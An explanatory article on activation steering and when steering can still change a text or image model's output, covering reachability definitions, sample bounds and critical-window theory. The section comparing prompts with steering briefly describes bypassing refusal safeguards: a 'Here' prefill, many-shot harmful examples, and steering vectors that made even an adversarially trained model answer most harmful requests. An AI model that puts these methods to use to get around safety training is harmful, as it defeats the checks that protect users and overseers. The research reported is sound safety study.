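# Windows of controllability: when steering can still change what a model generates

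## How do text and image models generate, and where can they be steered?

Generative models produce new text or images after training on large collections of existing examples. Most build an output in many steps, and at each step a neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes some of these activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector to them, to shift the output. Researchers have used it to alter the sentiment, topic and style of texts, and to make language models refuse more or fewer requests. The same change may redirect an output at one step but have little effect at another. An outcome's window of controllability is the set of steps at which an intervention can begin and still bring about that outcome with at least a stated probability.

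Suppose a language model is writing a 100-token hotel review (a token is a word or a piece of one). The first 50 tokens are positive, but now someone wants the finished review to be negative. Or suppose an image model is producing a picture of a dog on a beach in 50 steps. Halfway through, a dog-shaped patch has appeared at the left edge, but someone wants the dog on the right.

### Three ways of building an output

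Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write the common procedures as a single loop:

sₖ₊₁ = φ(sₖ, F(sₖ))

Here sₖ is the generation state after k steps, everything the model carries from one step to the next. F is the neural network, which runs in full at every step. The decoding rule φ turns the network's output into the next state, usually with some randomness. Model families differ in what the state contains and in what changes φ may make to it.

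Most language models are autoregressive: they generate text from left to right, one token per step. At each step, the network takes in the prompt and all tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding rule selects one token and appends it, and the longer sequence goes back into the network. When the model computes token 51 of the hotel review, tokens 1 to 50 are fixed and no later tokens exist. Standard decoding cannot delete or rewrite a token, so the warm opening will stay in the finished review. The overall verdict is still open, since a review that begins by praising the lobby can go on to describe the damp in the bedroom.

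Diffusion models, which produce most AI-generated images, work on the whole picture at once. The state is a grid of numbers of constant size (in many systems a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end). It starts as pure random noise, and one step is one denoising pass:

sₖ₊₁ = (sₖ − cₖ·F(sₖ)) / √aₖ + σₖzₖ

F(sₖ) is the network's estimate of the noise in the current picture, and cₖ determines how much of that estimate to subtract. aₖ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the signal that the noise schedule retains at this noise level, and σₖ scales the fresh random noise zₖ. Step 1 is the noisiest. Many diffusion papers number the steps in the opposite order, by how much noise remains.

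Every pass recomputes every value, so no part of the picture is final until the last pass. The procedure therefore allows the dog to move at step 26, but whether it will move depends on how the network responds to a half-formed dog on the left, which only experiments can determine. Each step also discards the previous state, which the loop cannot restore unless someone has saved a copy.

Flow matching, a close relative, adds no fresh noise and takes small deterministic steps, sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + F(sₖ)/K, where K is the total number of steps. If nobody intervenes, the starting noise alone determines the picture. An intervention at step 10 can still change it, so steering may be possible even when the outcome would otherwise be fixed from the start.

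The third procedure fills in masked text. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters. It starts from the prompt and a response consisting entirely of masks. At each pass the network predicts a token for every masked position at once, and the decoding rule keeps some of these predictions and masks the rest again. Time runs from 1 (fully masked) to 0 (finished), and a pass from time t to an earlier time s masks a share s/t of the predictions again. With 100 positions and ten evenly spaced passes, the first pass predicts 100 tokens and masks about 90 again, the second predicts those 90 and masks about 80, and so on. In one common variant, the rule keeps the predictions with the highest confidence. These can lie anywhere, so the last sentence of the hotel review may be in place before the middle exists.

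In masked text models, the decoding rule determines how much each step makes irreversible. Under the standard rule, as *LLaDA-o* (2026) describes it, tokens that the model has predicted and kept remain fixed. Several newer designs allow them to change. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses two probability thresholds. The model fills a mask when the probability of its top candidate exceeds the first, and replaces an existing token when the probability of a different candidate exceeds the second. It generates text in blocks from left to right and normally edits each block only until it is complete, though an optional mode reopens earlier blocks. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) turns a suspect token back into a mask instead of replacing it, and *Beyond Replacement* (2026) adds deletion and insertion.

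### Inside a single step

The network F is a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, every token position has its own activation vector h, which passes up through the stack. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write what one layer does at position i as two additions:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ(next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier positions, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position on its own. Each adds its output to the position's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A direction added at layer 20 therefore carries through to layer 21 and beyond, unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

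Attention projects the activations into queries, keys and values. Each earlier position supplies a key and a value, and the current position supplies a query. The match between the query and each key sets the weight of the corresponding value, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Since earlier positions in an autoregressive model do not attend to later ones, their keys and values do not change as the text grows. The model stores them in the key-value (KV) cache, so it does not have to recompute the whole sequence for each new token (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*). The generation state of a language model consists of the tokens so far and their cached keys and values.

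In ordinary generation the cache is redundant, because anyone with the tokens could rebuild it. This no longer holds once someone has steered the model, because the cache may then differ from what the same tokens alone would produce.

LLaDA has no such cache. Its attention runs in both directions, so a new token near the end changes the activations at the beginning, and *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) notes that each pass reprocesses the full sequence. Image diffusion likewise passes only the partly denoised image from one step to the next.

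### The steering vector

In its simplest form, activation steering replaces an activation vector h by

h' = h + αv

where v is a direction associated with some feature and α is the strength. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, found this to be the most popular way of steering. It rests on the assumption that the model represents the feature as a direction in its activation space, so that moving further along the direction means more of the feature.

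The usual recipe for v is a difference in means. One runs the model on examples that have the feature and on examples that lack it or show its opposite, averages the activations at a chosen layer within each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the feature) − mean(h without it)

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used this method to build a direction from unpleasant to pleasant states. They took 224 short first-person passages expressing pleasant states such as relief or serenity and 224 expressing unpleasant ones such as dread or frustration. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each passage and subtracted the mean for the unpleasant passages from the mean for the pleasant ones. They then removed the ten main directions along which 96 neutral passages vary, so that v would contain less of the general variation between texts. For the hotel review,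 one could contrast glowing reviews with bitter ones and apply the resulting direction with a negative α. For the dog, one could in principle contrast the activations that produce pictures with the dog on the right with those that produce pictures with it on the left.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its first half converts h into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its second half rebuilds h from that list as a sum, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, each f is the strength of one feature, and each d is that feature's direction. The list is longer than h because models seem to pack more concepts into their activations than the activations have dimensions, and the autoencoder is meant to separate them. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by inspecting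 the inputs on which it is strongest, or by raising it and observing the output. If a feature tracks complaints, its direction d can serve as v. Wehner and colleagues caution that training does not guarantee a feature for the concept one wants, and that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict the effect of changing its strength.

Neither recipe produces a vector that changes only the intended concept. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of them must overlap, and steering one will change others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap to explain why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others. Its experiments on 100 concepts support the proposed geometry, in which the outcome for an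 individual input remains unpredictable. If steering fails at token 51 of one review, the cause may therefore be that particular review, and it takes many reviews to show that the step caused the failure.

### Layer, onset, span and strength

Anyone who applies the formula has to fix four things, which are easy to run together.

| Choice | What it sets | Hotel review | Dog picture |
|---|---|---|---|
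| Layer | Depth within one step | Layer 26 of 80 | A middle layer of the denoising network |
| Onset | Step at which the push begins | Token 51 | Pass 26 |
| Steering span | Number of steps with the push switched on | 10 tokens | 5 passes |
| Strength | Size of each push, α | As large as fluency allows | As large as image quality allows |

People most often confuse layer with onset, because they call both early or late. The model runs through all its layers again for every token, so steering at an early layer can start at any point in the text. The choice of layer also matters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model, to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered against those instructions at one layer after another. Honesty recovered most around layer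 26 and compassion around layer 29. When they added the compassion vector uniformly beyond layer 30 at high strength, the text lost much of its coherence.

Steering strength has no common unit, so the same number in two papers can mean quite different pushes. Herbster and colleagues scale v so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average distance between the two groups of examples, whereas Berg and Kaiser state strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation vector. In practice, output quality limits how strong the steering can be. Herbster and colleagues selected settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence the unsteered model shows under a benign prompt.

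The effects of onset and span are hard to separate. Wehner and colleagues report that some researchers steer at every generated token, while others steer only at the last token of the prompt and hope that the effect carries through. Comparing those two practices varies the span but leaves the onset near the start, so we learn little about steering that begins at token 51. A study that moves the onset can also change the span. If steering always continues to the end of a 100-token review, an onset at token 11 gives 90 steered tokens and an onset at token 51 gives 50, so a weaker effect might reflect either the later start or the smaller number of steered tokens. Raising α to compensate may not solve this. When Berg and Kaiser held the total amount of steering constant, concentrating it in one exposure tended to produce larger effects than spreading it over several.

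### How a push outlasts itself

Suppose someone steers the hotel review towards the negative for tokens 51 to 60 and then stops. The steering can still affect token 61 in two ways, even though it isn't applied to that token directly.

The first route runs through the cache. A push at layer 26 alters the keys and values that the steered tokens store at the layers above, and every later token attends to them. This happens even when the steered tokens are the same ones the model would have produced without steering. The layer equations also imply that a push after the last layer leaves nothing in the cache, since no keys or values remain to be computed. Belitsky and colleagues use only this route. They let the model process the prompt, add steering vectors once to the stored keys and values at a single position, and do not intervene again during generation.

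The second route is the generated text. If steering makes the model write "but the room smelled of damp", those words become part of the context, and the model can continue the complaint without further steering.

Berg and Kaiser separated the two routes experimentally. A language model writes six short passages about each of two meaningless "zones", with steering switched on for only one zone. Steering then stops and the model chooses a zone. To isolate the effect of the words, they fed the transcript through the model again without steering, which kept the tokens the same but removed steering's effect on the cache. The words alone shifted the choice, and the original cache generally shifted it further. In a second version, the model wrote all the passages unsteered, and the researchers applied steering only while rebuilding the cache. The choice still shifted in proportion to the steering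 strength, by a similar amount, while steering in random directions at equal strength had much less effect.

Both routes showed up in five of the seven models, which is good evidence that a push can persist even when there is no trace of it in the text. But the outcome was a single choice between two labels, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the turn in a long review would come from the cache and how much from the words.

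In other kinds of generation, the loop leaves a push fewer ways to affect later steps. LLaDA recomputes all its activations at every pass, so a push lasts only through the tokens it caused the model to keep. LLaDA2.1 caches earlier context, so a push should also be able to carry over from one block to the next through the cached activations. In the picture of the dog, a push at step 26 affects step 27 only by changing the picture.

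## What does it mean that an outcome is still reachable?

Whether the hotel review can still turn negative at token 51 depends on which pushes we allow and what counts as a negative review. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a changing system, has standard definitions for such questions. For example, a ship's reachable set over the next ten minutes is all the headings it can take up in that time, given its present course and rudder limits. The same idea applies to a language model halfway through a text.

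In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) were the first to analyse language models this way. They treated prompts as the inputs and meanings, defined as classes of equivalent sentences, as the targets. They argued that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, "albeit with small probability", and that under further conditions it can reach a chosen meaning almost certainly. The proofs rest on idealised assumptions, and *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) notes that the probabilities may be negligible in practice.

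In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested which tokens a short optimised prompt, placed before a Wikipedia passage, could make the most likely next token. On three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, prompts of at most ten tokens could produce the passage's actual next token at least 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens that the model originally ranked highest, the figure was at least 85%. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. An input can evidently change the prediction for a single token a great deal, but we can infer little from this about a finished review, which can contain a negative word and still be positive overall.

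### Reachable and controllable sets

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, supply the definitions on which the rest of this section builds. They describe a dialogue with a text or image model as a control system. The state s is what the model has just produced, or the opening prompt at the start. The input u is anything the user or designer can vary, such as the next prompt. The model turns the states and inputs so far into the next state, and a readout h turns that state into a number or category, such as the formality of a text or the number of cars in a picture. The reachable set from a starting state s₀ after t time steps, with inputs from a set U, is

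R(s₀, U, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U give h(sₜ) = y}

A set of readout values is controllable if every starting state can reach every value in the set. A single starting state that can't reach one of the values breaks this condition, so a weaker version requires only that a stated share of starting states can reach each value. Cheng and colleagues give an example with four conversation openings and requests for sentences of 1 to 10 words. If exactly three of the four openings can lead to a sentence of each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8, then {2, 3, 5, 8} is controllable from 75% of starting states. The three openings can differ for each length.

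Many readouts, such as a formality score between 0 and 1, are continuous, but a model with a finite vocabulary can write only finitely many texts of a given length. A score of exactly 0.3 might therefore be unreachable simply because no text happens to have it. To avoid this, the quantized reachable set allows an error γ:

Rᵧ(s₀, U, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U give |h(sₜ) − y| ≤ γ}

### How many samples does an estimate need?

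Nobody can work out these sets from the equations of a large network, so Cheng and colleagues estimate them by running the model on randomly sampled inputs and recording which readout values occur. They divide the range of the readout into N bins and ignore any bin that a sampled input hits with probability below p.

If a bin has a probability of at least p, the chance that m independent runs all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to no more than δ, the error one is willing to tolerate, and solving for m gives

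m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The N appears on its own because m runs can't fill more than m bins. For ten bins and p = δ = 0.05, the bound is 104 runs, and for 100 bins it is 149. It holds for any model and any number of time steps. In a check on one language model, about 40 runs would have been enough where the bound required 104. Rare outcomes cost much more. For eight bins, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 5,073 runs. (The paper's own example has 2,204, which is what one gets by combining a base-10 logarithm with a natural one.)

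The bound covers only what the sampled inputs produce. If one unusual prompt in ten thousand would have led to the missing value, 104 random requests will probably not include it. An empty bin therefore means, at 95% confidence, that the sampled kind of request leads there less than 5% of the time, which doesn't rule out that some input does. Bhargava and colleagues searched for the best prompt instead of sampling at random. Such a search proves that an outcome is reachable if it succeeds, but it can fail even when a working prompt exists.

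For controllable sets, one also has to sample starting states. Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set from each of n starting states and keep only the values that appear in all of them, with

n ≥ log(εδ) / log(1 − λ)

Here λ is the share of starting states for which a value may be out of reach, and ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include. With λ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the method requires 57 starting states. The estimate is strict because it keeps only the values that appear every time. A value that 95% of starting states can reach meets the 90% standard, but if the other 5% can't produce it, it has only about a one-in-twenty chance of appearing in all 57 samples. The published controllable sets may therefore leave out values that most starting prompts can reach. Amo Alonso and Pavone avoid this problem in their restatement of the method by keeping every value that at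 least a share 1 − λ of the sampled states can reach.

### What the dialogue experiments found

In their main text experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three language models with 3 or 4 billion parameters for a short story with a given formality score from 0 to 1. Each dialogue began with an unrelated conversation opening. After each answer, they used a fixed template to give the model the requested and achieved scores and ask for another attempt, for up to five turns. When the first request contained no examples, none of the models could cover the full formality range from 90% of starting prompts. With five example texts in that request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

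Feedback did not always help. When asked for a formality of 25.65%, Qwen3-4B scored 12.27% and then 25.24%. But when asked for 96.31%, it gave four answers that scored between 99.62% and 99.72%, and then a fifth that was identical to the second.

Success on one task did not predict success on another. When the task was to write sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B often fell back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat", but it was the only one of the three to achieve full control over whether a number was even or odd. Within the Qwen family, coverage grew with model size between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Without examples, even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

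One image experiment, similar to the dog on the beach, asked for an object at the centre or in one of the four corners of a white picture, for 80 kinds of object. The models tended to put the object in the centre. The best of them, FLUX-s, could reach all five positions but often did not put the object where the prompt asked. When asked for 0 to 20 copies of an object, FLUX-s was typically off by about 3.5. When the prompt specified colour saturation, FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, covered the whole range, but the correlation between request and result was below 0.1, so asking for a level of saturation gave almost no control over which level appeared. Cheng and colleagues call the match between request and result calibration, and treat it as separate from reachability.

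In all of these experiments, a time step is a whole dialogue turn and the inputs are prompts, although the definitions also allow activation steering. The model writes a new answer at every turn and the readout scores only that answer, so a poor second answer doesn't necessarily prevent a good third one. The controllable set can therefore grow as the dialogue continues, and it did in the formality task without examples. In a single hotel review, however, the first 50 tokens stay in the text, and the readout scores them together with the rest.

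### Reachability within one generation

For the steps within one generation, Amo Alonso and Pavone add an input uₖ to the loop that turns one generation state into the next:

sₖ₊₁ = φ(sₖ, F(sₖ), uₖ)

The input may depend on the current state, so a controller can push harder when a review is moving away from the target and stop once it has turned back. Choosing the input well is difficult because each push changes the state that all later steps and pushes act on. In this approach, the best controller minimises an expected penalty that combines the finished output's distance from the target with the total size of the pushes. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a real model, though trained approximations exist. The accompanying account of reachable sets, however, covers only dialogue turns.

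The step-by-step definitions and proofs from here to the end of the three-token example are original to this reference. They apply standard control theory and probability to a single generation and are not published findings about any model.

Let x be the finished output after K steps. The reachable set after k steps is

Rₖ(sₖ) = {y : some admissible pushes at the remaining steps give h(x) = y with probability above zero}

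As generation proceeds, this set can only shrink or stay the same. Suppose a value y is reachable from sₖ₊₁. Then some admissible sequence of pushes can lead from sₖ₊₁ to an output with that value. Now put in front of this sequence whatever happened at step k + 1, whether a push or nothing, since that led from sₖ to sₖ₊₁. The longer sequence can lead from sₖ to y, so y was already reachable one step earlier:

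Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) ⊆ Rₖ(sₖ)

The proof applies to both text and images. It does not show how fast the set of reachable outcomes shrinks, and it compares only successive states of one run, so more outcomes may still be reachable at token 51 of one review than at token 11 of another. It also requires the admissible interventions to stay the same. Doing nothing must be allowed at every step, someone who intervenes early must still be able to intervene later, and nobody may return to a saved earlier state, because that could enlarge the set again.

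Many experiments restrict the pushes in a way that breaks the second condition. Suppose steering always begins at the onset and lasts ten tokens. An onset at token 11 allows pushes only on tokens 11 to 20, and an onset at token 51 only on tokens 51 to 60, so neither option includes the other. Success may then rise with a later onset without contradicting the proof, because the experiment measures what one steering procedure achieves at different times, not everything that is reachable.

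### Why strength and quality need limits

Without limits on the pushes, the question becomes trivial. Suppose the model gives the word "damp" a probability of 0.001. Adding α to the word's logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability, changes that probability to

0.001eᵅ / (0.001eᵅ + 0.999)

which exceeds 0.999 at α = 14. Anyone who can do this at every step can dictate the rest of the review, and the reachable set then contains every review that begins with the given 50 tokens. For an image model, a large enough push at the last pass could replace the whole picture, so nothing would ever become unreachable. In both cases, the answer would tell us nothing about the model. Bhargava and colleagues exclude the corresponding case for prompts, in which the input simply overwrites the model's own tokens.

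Because strong pushes also damage the output, researchers have built limits into the steering itself, in two contrasting ways. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, introduced LiSeCo, which uses the smallest push that meets a requirement. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates from the activation h whether the text is toxic. If the estimate exceeds a threshold p, LiSeCo changes the activation to

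h' = h + (c − w·h)w / ‖w‖², with c = log(1/p − 1)

where w is the classifier's direction from toxic to non-toxic. This moves h by the shortest distance that brings the estimate down to p. If the estimate is already low enough, LiSeCo does nothing. The guarantee concerns the classifier's estimate at each layer, so the finished text can still be toxic if the classifier is wrong.

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes a method that first records the model's activations on prompts showing the desired behaviour. During generation, it steers as strongly as possible while keeping each activation within a set distance of the recorded ones.

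The target can also include quality, such as a review that is both negative and fluent. Fluency is then a property of the finished output, like sentiment, so the proof that the reachable set shrinks still holds.

### From possible to probable

Since decoding usually involves chance, almost every token could appear at any step. A negative verdict might therefore remain in the reachable set until the last few tokens, even if its probability is one in a billion. A useful definition has to say how probable the outcome must be, so we need two quantities:

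- qₖ is the probability of the target outcome if nobody intervenes after step k.
- Vₖ is the highest probability of that outcome that any admissible way of steering can achieve after step k.

qₖ describes commitment. If it is close to 0 or 1, the current state has all but settled the outcome unless someone intervenes. In an unsteered run, qₖ is the average of its possible values one step later, weighted by their probabilities:

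qₖ = E[qₖ₊₁ | sₖ]

A quantity with this property is called a martingale. If half of all unsteered reviews end up negative, the average of qₖ over many reviews is 0.5 at every token. Within each review, qₖ moves up and down until it ends at 0 or 1. When most of that movement happens within a few steps, those steps are called a critical window.

Vₖ follows a different rule. The best way of steering chooses the next push u so that the average of Vₖ₊₁ is as high as possible. Doing nothing is one of the options, so it can't beat the best one:

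Vₖ = maxᵤ E[Vₖ₊₁ | sₖ, u] ≥ E[Vₖ₊₁ | sₖ, no push]

Along an unsteered run, Vₖ is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that on average it falls or stays level. It can still rise by chance at a single step. For example, if an unsteered model writes that the bedroom was damp, a negative verdict becomes easier to reach than it was one token earlier.

The average of Vₖ over many unsteered runs therefore never rises. A window of controllability defined by this average can close only once, although the window in an individual run can close and reopen.

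Any one steering method achieves at most Vₖ, so its measured success rate is a lower bound on Vₖ, apart from sampling error. If one vector fails at token 51, another vector, layer or schedule might still succeed.

The two quantities can also differ widely. Flow matching involves no chance after the starting noise, so qₖ is 0 or 1 before the first step, yet Vₖ may remain high for many steps. Resampling the rest of an output measures commitment, but not whether steering would still work.

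### A three-token example

Suppose a text consists of three tokens, each either positive or negative, and the majority decides the outcome. We want a negative text. Each token has a 50% chance of being negative without steering and an 80% chance with it. The tokens do not influence one another.

If steering starts at once, the text is negative when all three tokens are negative or exactly two are:

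0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If the first token is unsteered, it is negative half the time. When it is negative, at least one of the two steered tokens must also be negative, which has a probability of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. When it is positive, both steered tokens must be negative, which has a probability of 0.8² = 0.64. The overall probability is the average of the two, 0.80.

After two unsteered tokens, both are negative in a quarter of cases, and the target is certain. In half, there is one of each, and steering the third token reaches the target with a probability of 0.80. In the remaining quarter, both are positive and the target is unreachable. The overall probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.65, compared with 0.50 without any steering.

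| Tokens so far | Share of unsteered runs | q: nobody steers | V: steering starts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 | 0.896 |
| Negative | 50% | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Positive | 50% | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Two negative | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Two positive | 25% | 0 | 0 |

At every stage, the average of q is 0.50, while the average of V falls from 0.896 to 0.80, 0.65 and finally 0.50. If we require a success rate of at least 75%, the window includes steering that starts at the first or second token, but not at the third. In an individual run, however, the window can close and then reopen. After one positive token, V is 0.64, which is too low, but if the unsteered second token is negative, V rises to 0.80.

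After two positive tokens, the outcome is fixed, although the model still has a third to write. Even steering that made the third token certain to be negative would leave a positive majority.

The example also shows how onset and span can be confused. Suppose we may steer only one token and must choose its position in advance. Steering the first token gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and so does steering the second or third. When the span is fixed, the onset makes no difference, so the whole decline from 0.896 to 0.65 comes from having fewer tokens left to steer. In a real text, an early word also influences later ones, so steering early may have a larger effect. Testing this requires varying the onset while keeping the span the same.

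### Prompts and steering lead to different states

Prompts and steering are different kinds of admissible intervention, so their reachable sets may differ. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that they do differ for internal states, because adding a steering vector almost surely (with probability one) produces activations that no prompt can produce.

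The basic reason is that prompts are sequences of tokens, which can be listed one by one, whereas activations are vectors of continuous numbers. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and a random shift has no chance of moving one exactly onto another.

Researchers compute real steering vectors from the model they steer, however, so the vectors aren't random. The proof therefore treats the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's natural activation as a function of the model's weights. For networks with certain smooth components, this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights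 for which the distance is not zero. Models start training from random weights, and an earlier theorem shows that ordinary training does not create exact matches between the activations for different prompts. The result covers vectors computed as a difference in means with at least two examples in each group. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

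Mishra and colleagues also tested three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary, one position at a time. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token, on any model or prompt. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, so steering seems to have moved the activations away from that prompt without bringing them near another.

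The theorem concerns only exact equality, so a prompt might still come close to a steered state. The proof also assumes exact numbers. Computers round them, but a test with heavily rounded weights gave the same result. Most importantly for reachability, different internal states can lead to the same readout. When Mishra and colleagues put 32 or 64 examples of harmful requests and answers into the prompt, a model began to answer such requests, as it did under steering, even though its activations were further from the steered ones than they were without the examples.

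In a simpler test, Mishra and colleagues made models begin their answer with the word "Here", which had nearly the same effect as steering on one model but not on another. On 572 harmful requests, it raised the share that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered from 16% to 96%, close to the 98% under steering. A version of Llama-3-8B specially trained against such attacks answered none of the requests after "Here", but 91% under steering.

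A comparison between prompting and steering has to test each method separately and use finished outputs of similar quality. Steering may achieve outcomes that prompting alone cannot, such as the formality scores that a model could not reach through dialogue.

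## Why are features often settled within a few steps?

In unsteered runs, researchers have often seen most of the movement of an outcome's probability qₖ to 0 or 1 happen within a short stretch, the critical window, rather than gradually over all the tokens. Li, Karan and Chen (2025) explain this in *Blink of an eye* with a theory that covers image diffusion, masked text models and autoregressive language models. In outline, a model's possible outputs fall into groups, such as positive and negative reviews, and an unfinished output at first fits several groups about equally well. Once it contains enough evidence for one group, nearly all its continuations belong to that group. The amount of evidence needed often does not grow with the length of the output, so the change can look abrupt in a long output.

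### Erasing and regenerating

The theory is based on what Li and colleagues call the forward-reverse experiment. We take a finished output that has some feature, erase part of it, let the model fill in what is missing, and check whether the feature is still there. Erasing means cutting tokens from the end for a language model, adding noise for an image model, and masking tokens again for a masked text model. If we cut the last ten tokens from a 100-token negative hotel review, the complaint about the damp bedroom is probably still in the text, and the new ending will be negative too. If we cut 95, only "We stayed here in May" may remain, and the new review could be positive.

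Erasing reverses generation, so a heavily erased output corresponds to an early step. In a language model the correspondence is exact, because cutting the last t tokens from a text of T tokens leaves the text the model had written after T − t steps. The experiment therefore measures how committed the model was at that step.

For images the match is looser, because the added noise is fresh, so the noisy picture differs from the one the model passed through. Georgiev and colleagues (2023) instead restarted generation from pictures the model had passed through. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) compare the two procedures and expect fresh noise to destroy a feature at a lower noise level, since the noise can itself change the feature. But their fresh-noise procedure also works for deterministic models such as flow matching, where restarting from a saved state would reproduce the same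 picture every time.

### Measuring how well two groups can be told apart

The theory divides the model's outputs into groups, each with its own distribution and its own share of the total. A feature is a set of these groups. For example, "cat" might consist of brown cats, black cats and white cats. Researchers choose how to divide the outputs, and could equally well divide them into right and wrong answers.

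The theory compares groups by their total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose 30% of positive reviews start with "Lovely" and the rest with "We", while only 10% of negative reviews start with "Lovely". The distance between the two groups after one token is then ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Someone who sees the first word of a review, and knows that both kinds are equally common, can guess its kind correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2, or 60%.

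Further tokens can only help the guesser, because the guesser can ignore them. More generally, processing a sample cannot increase the total variation distance, whether by cutting tokens, adding noise or running a model on what is left. The proof relies mainly on this rule, which is called the data processing inequality.

### The main theorem

Suppose we start with pictures of brown cats and want to erase just enough that the model, when it regenerates them, produces cats of every colour but still only cats. The amount of erasure has to meet two requirements for some small number ε:

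- TV(erased brown cats, erased cats) ≤ ε, so that the colour is no longer recognisable.
- TV(erased cats, erased other pictures) ≥ 1 − ε², so that the cat still is.

If both hold, Li and colleagues prove that

TV(regenerated pictures, cats of every colour) ≤ ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the share of other pictures divided by the share of cats. When half of all pictures are cats and ε = 0.1, the distance is at most 0.17. The bound is weaker for rare features. If only a tenth of the pictures are cats, W is 9 and the bound rises to 0.74, which guarantees very little. Getting back to 0.17 would take an ε of about 0.023.

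The proof adds up two errors. One comes from starting with brown cats instead of all cats. After erasing, the two groups are within ε of each other, and since regeneration is a form of processing, it can't move them further apart. The other error arises because the model can also produce things other than cats. Imagine a second model that regenerates pictures in the same way but can only produce cats. Given erased cats of every colour, it would return exactly the original distribution. The real model deviates from this only to the extent that an erased cat leaves some probability for other kinds of picture. By Bayes' rule, that probability is on average at most

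max(1, W) · ½√(1 − TV²)

where TV is the distance between erased cats and erased other pictures. Because this distance is at least 1 − ε², the square root is at most √2 · ε, which gives the second term of the bound.

The theory assumes that erasing proceeds in stages, each working on what the previous one left, and that generation exactly reverses the erasing. It does not depend on the number of pixels or the length of the text. It does not apply to a model that produces a whole picture in a single pass, because such a model has no stages. Language models meet the second assumption automatically, because the distribution in question is the model's own, but trained image models meet it only approximately.

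A critical window is the range of erasure in which the result switches from one group to a larger one. Brown cats come back brown with less erasure than this, and in any colour with more. During generation, the colour is therefore undecided before the window and settled after it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable range exists. If brown cats resembled brown dogs more than black cats, any noise that hid the colour might also hide the fact that the animal was a cat. The theorem also doesn't show that the window is short, so its length has to be worked out case by case.

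### Two clusters of pictures

Suppose an image model produces two equally common kinds of picture, with the dog on the left or on the right. Each kind forms a bell-shaped cloud of points with a spread of 1 in every direction. The clouds are centred at μ and −μ, each 20 from the midpoint. Adding noise for a time t moves the centres to e⁻ᵗμ and −e⁻ᵗμ but keeps the spread at 1. Generation runs from high noise times down to 0, when the picture is finished.

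In the February 2025 version of the paper, Li and colleagues give the two ends of the window as

T_before = ln ‖μ‖ + ln 2 + ln(1/ε)

T_after = ln ‖μ‖ − ln ln(1/(2ε²))

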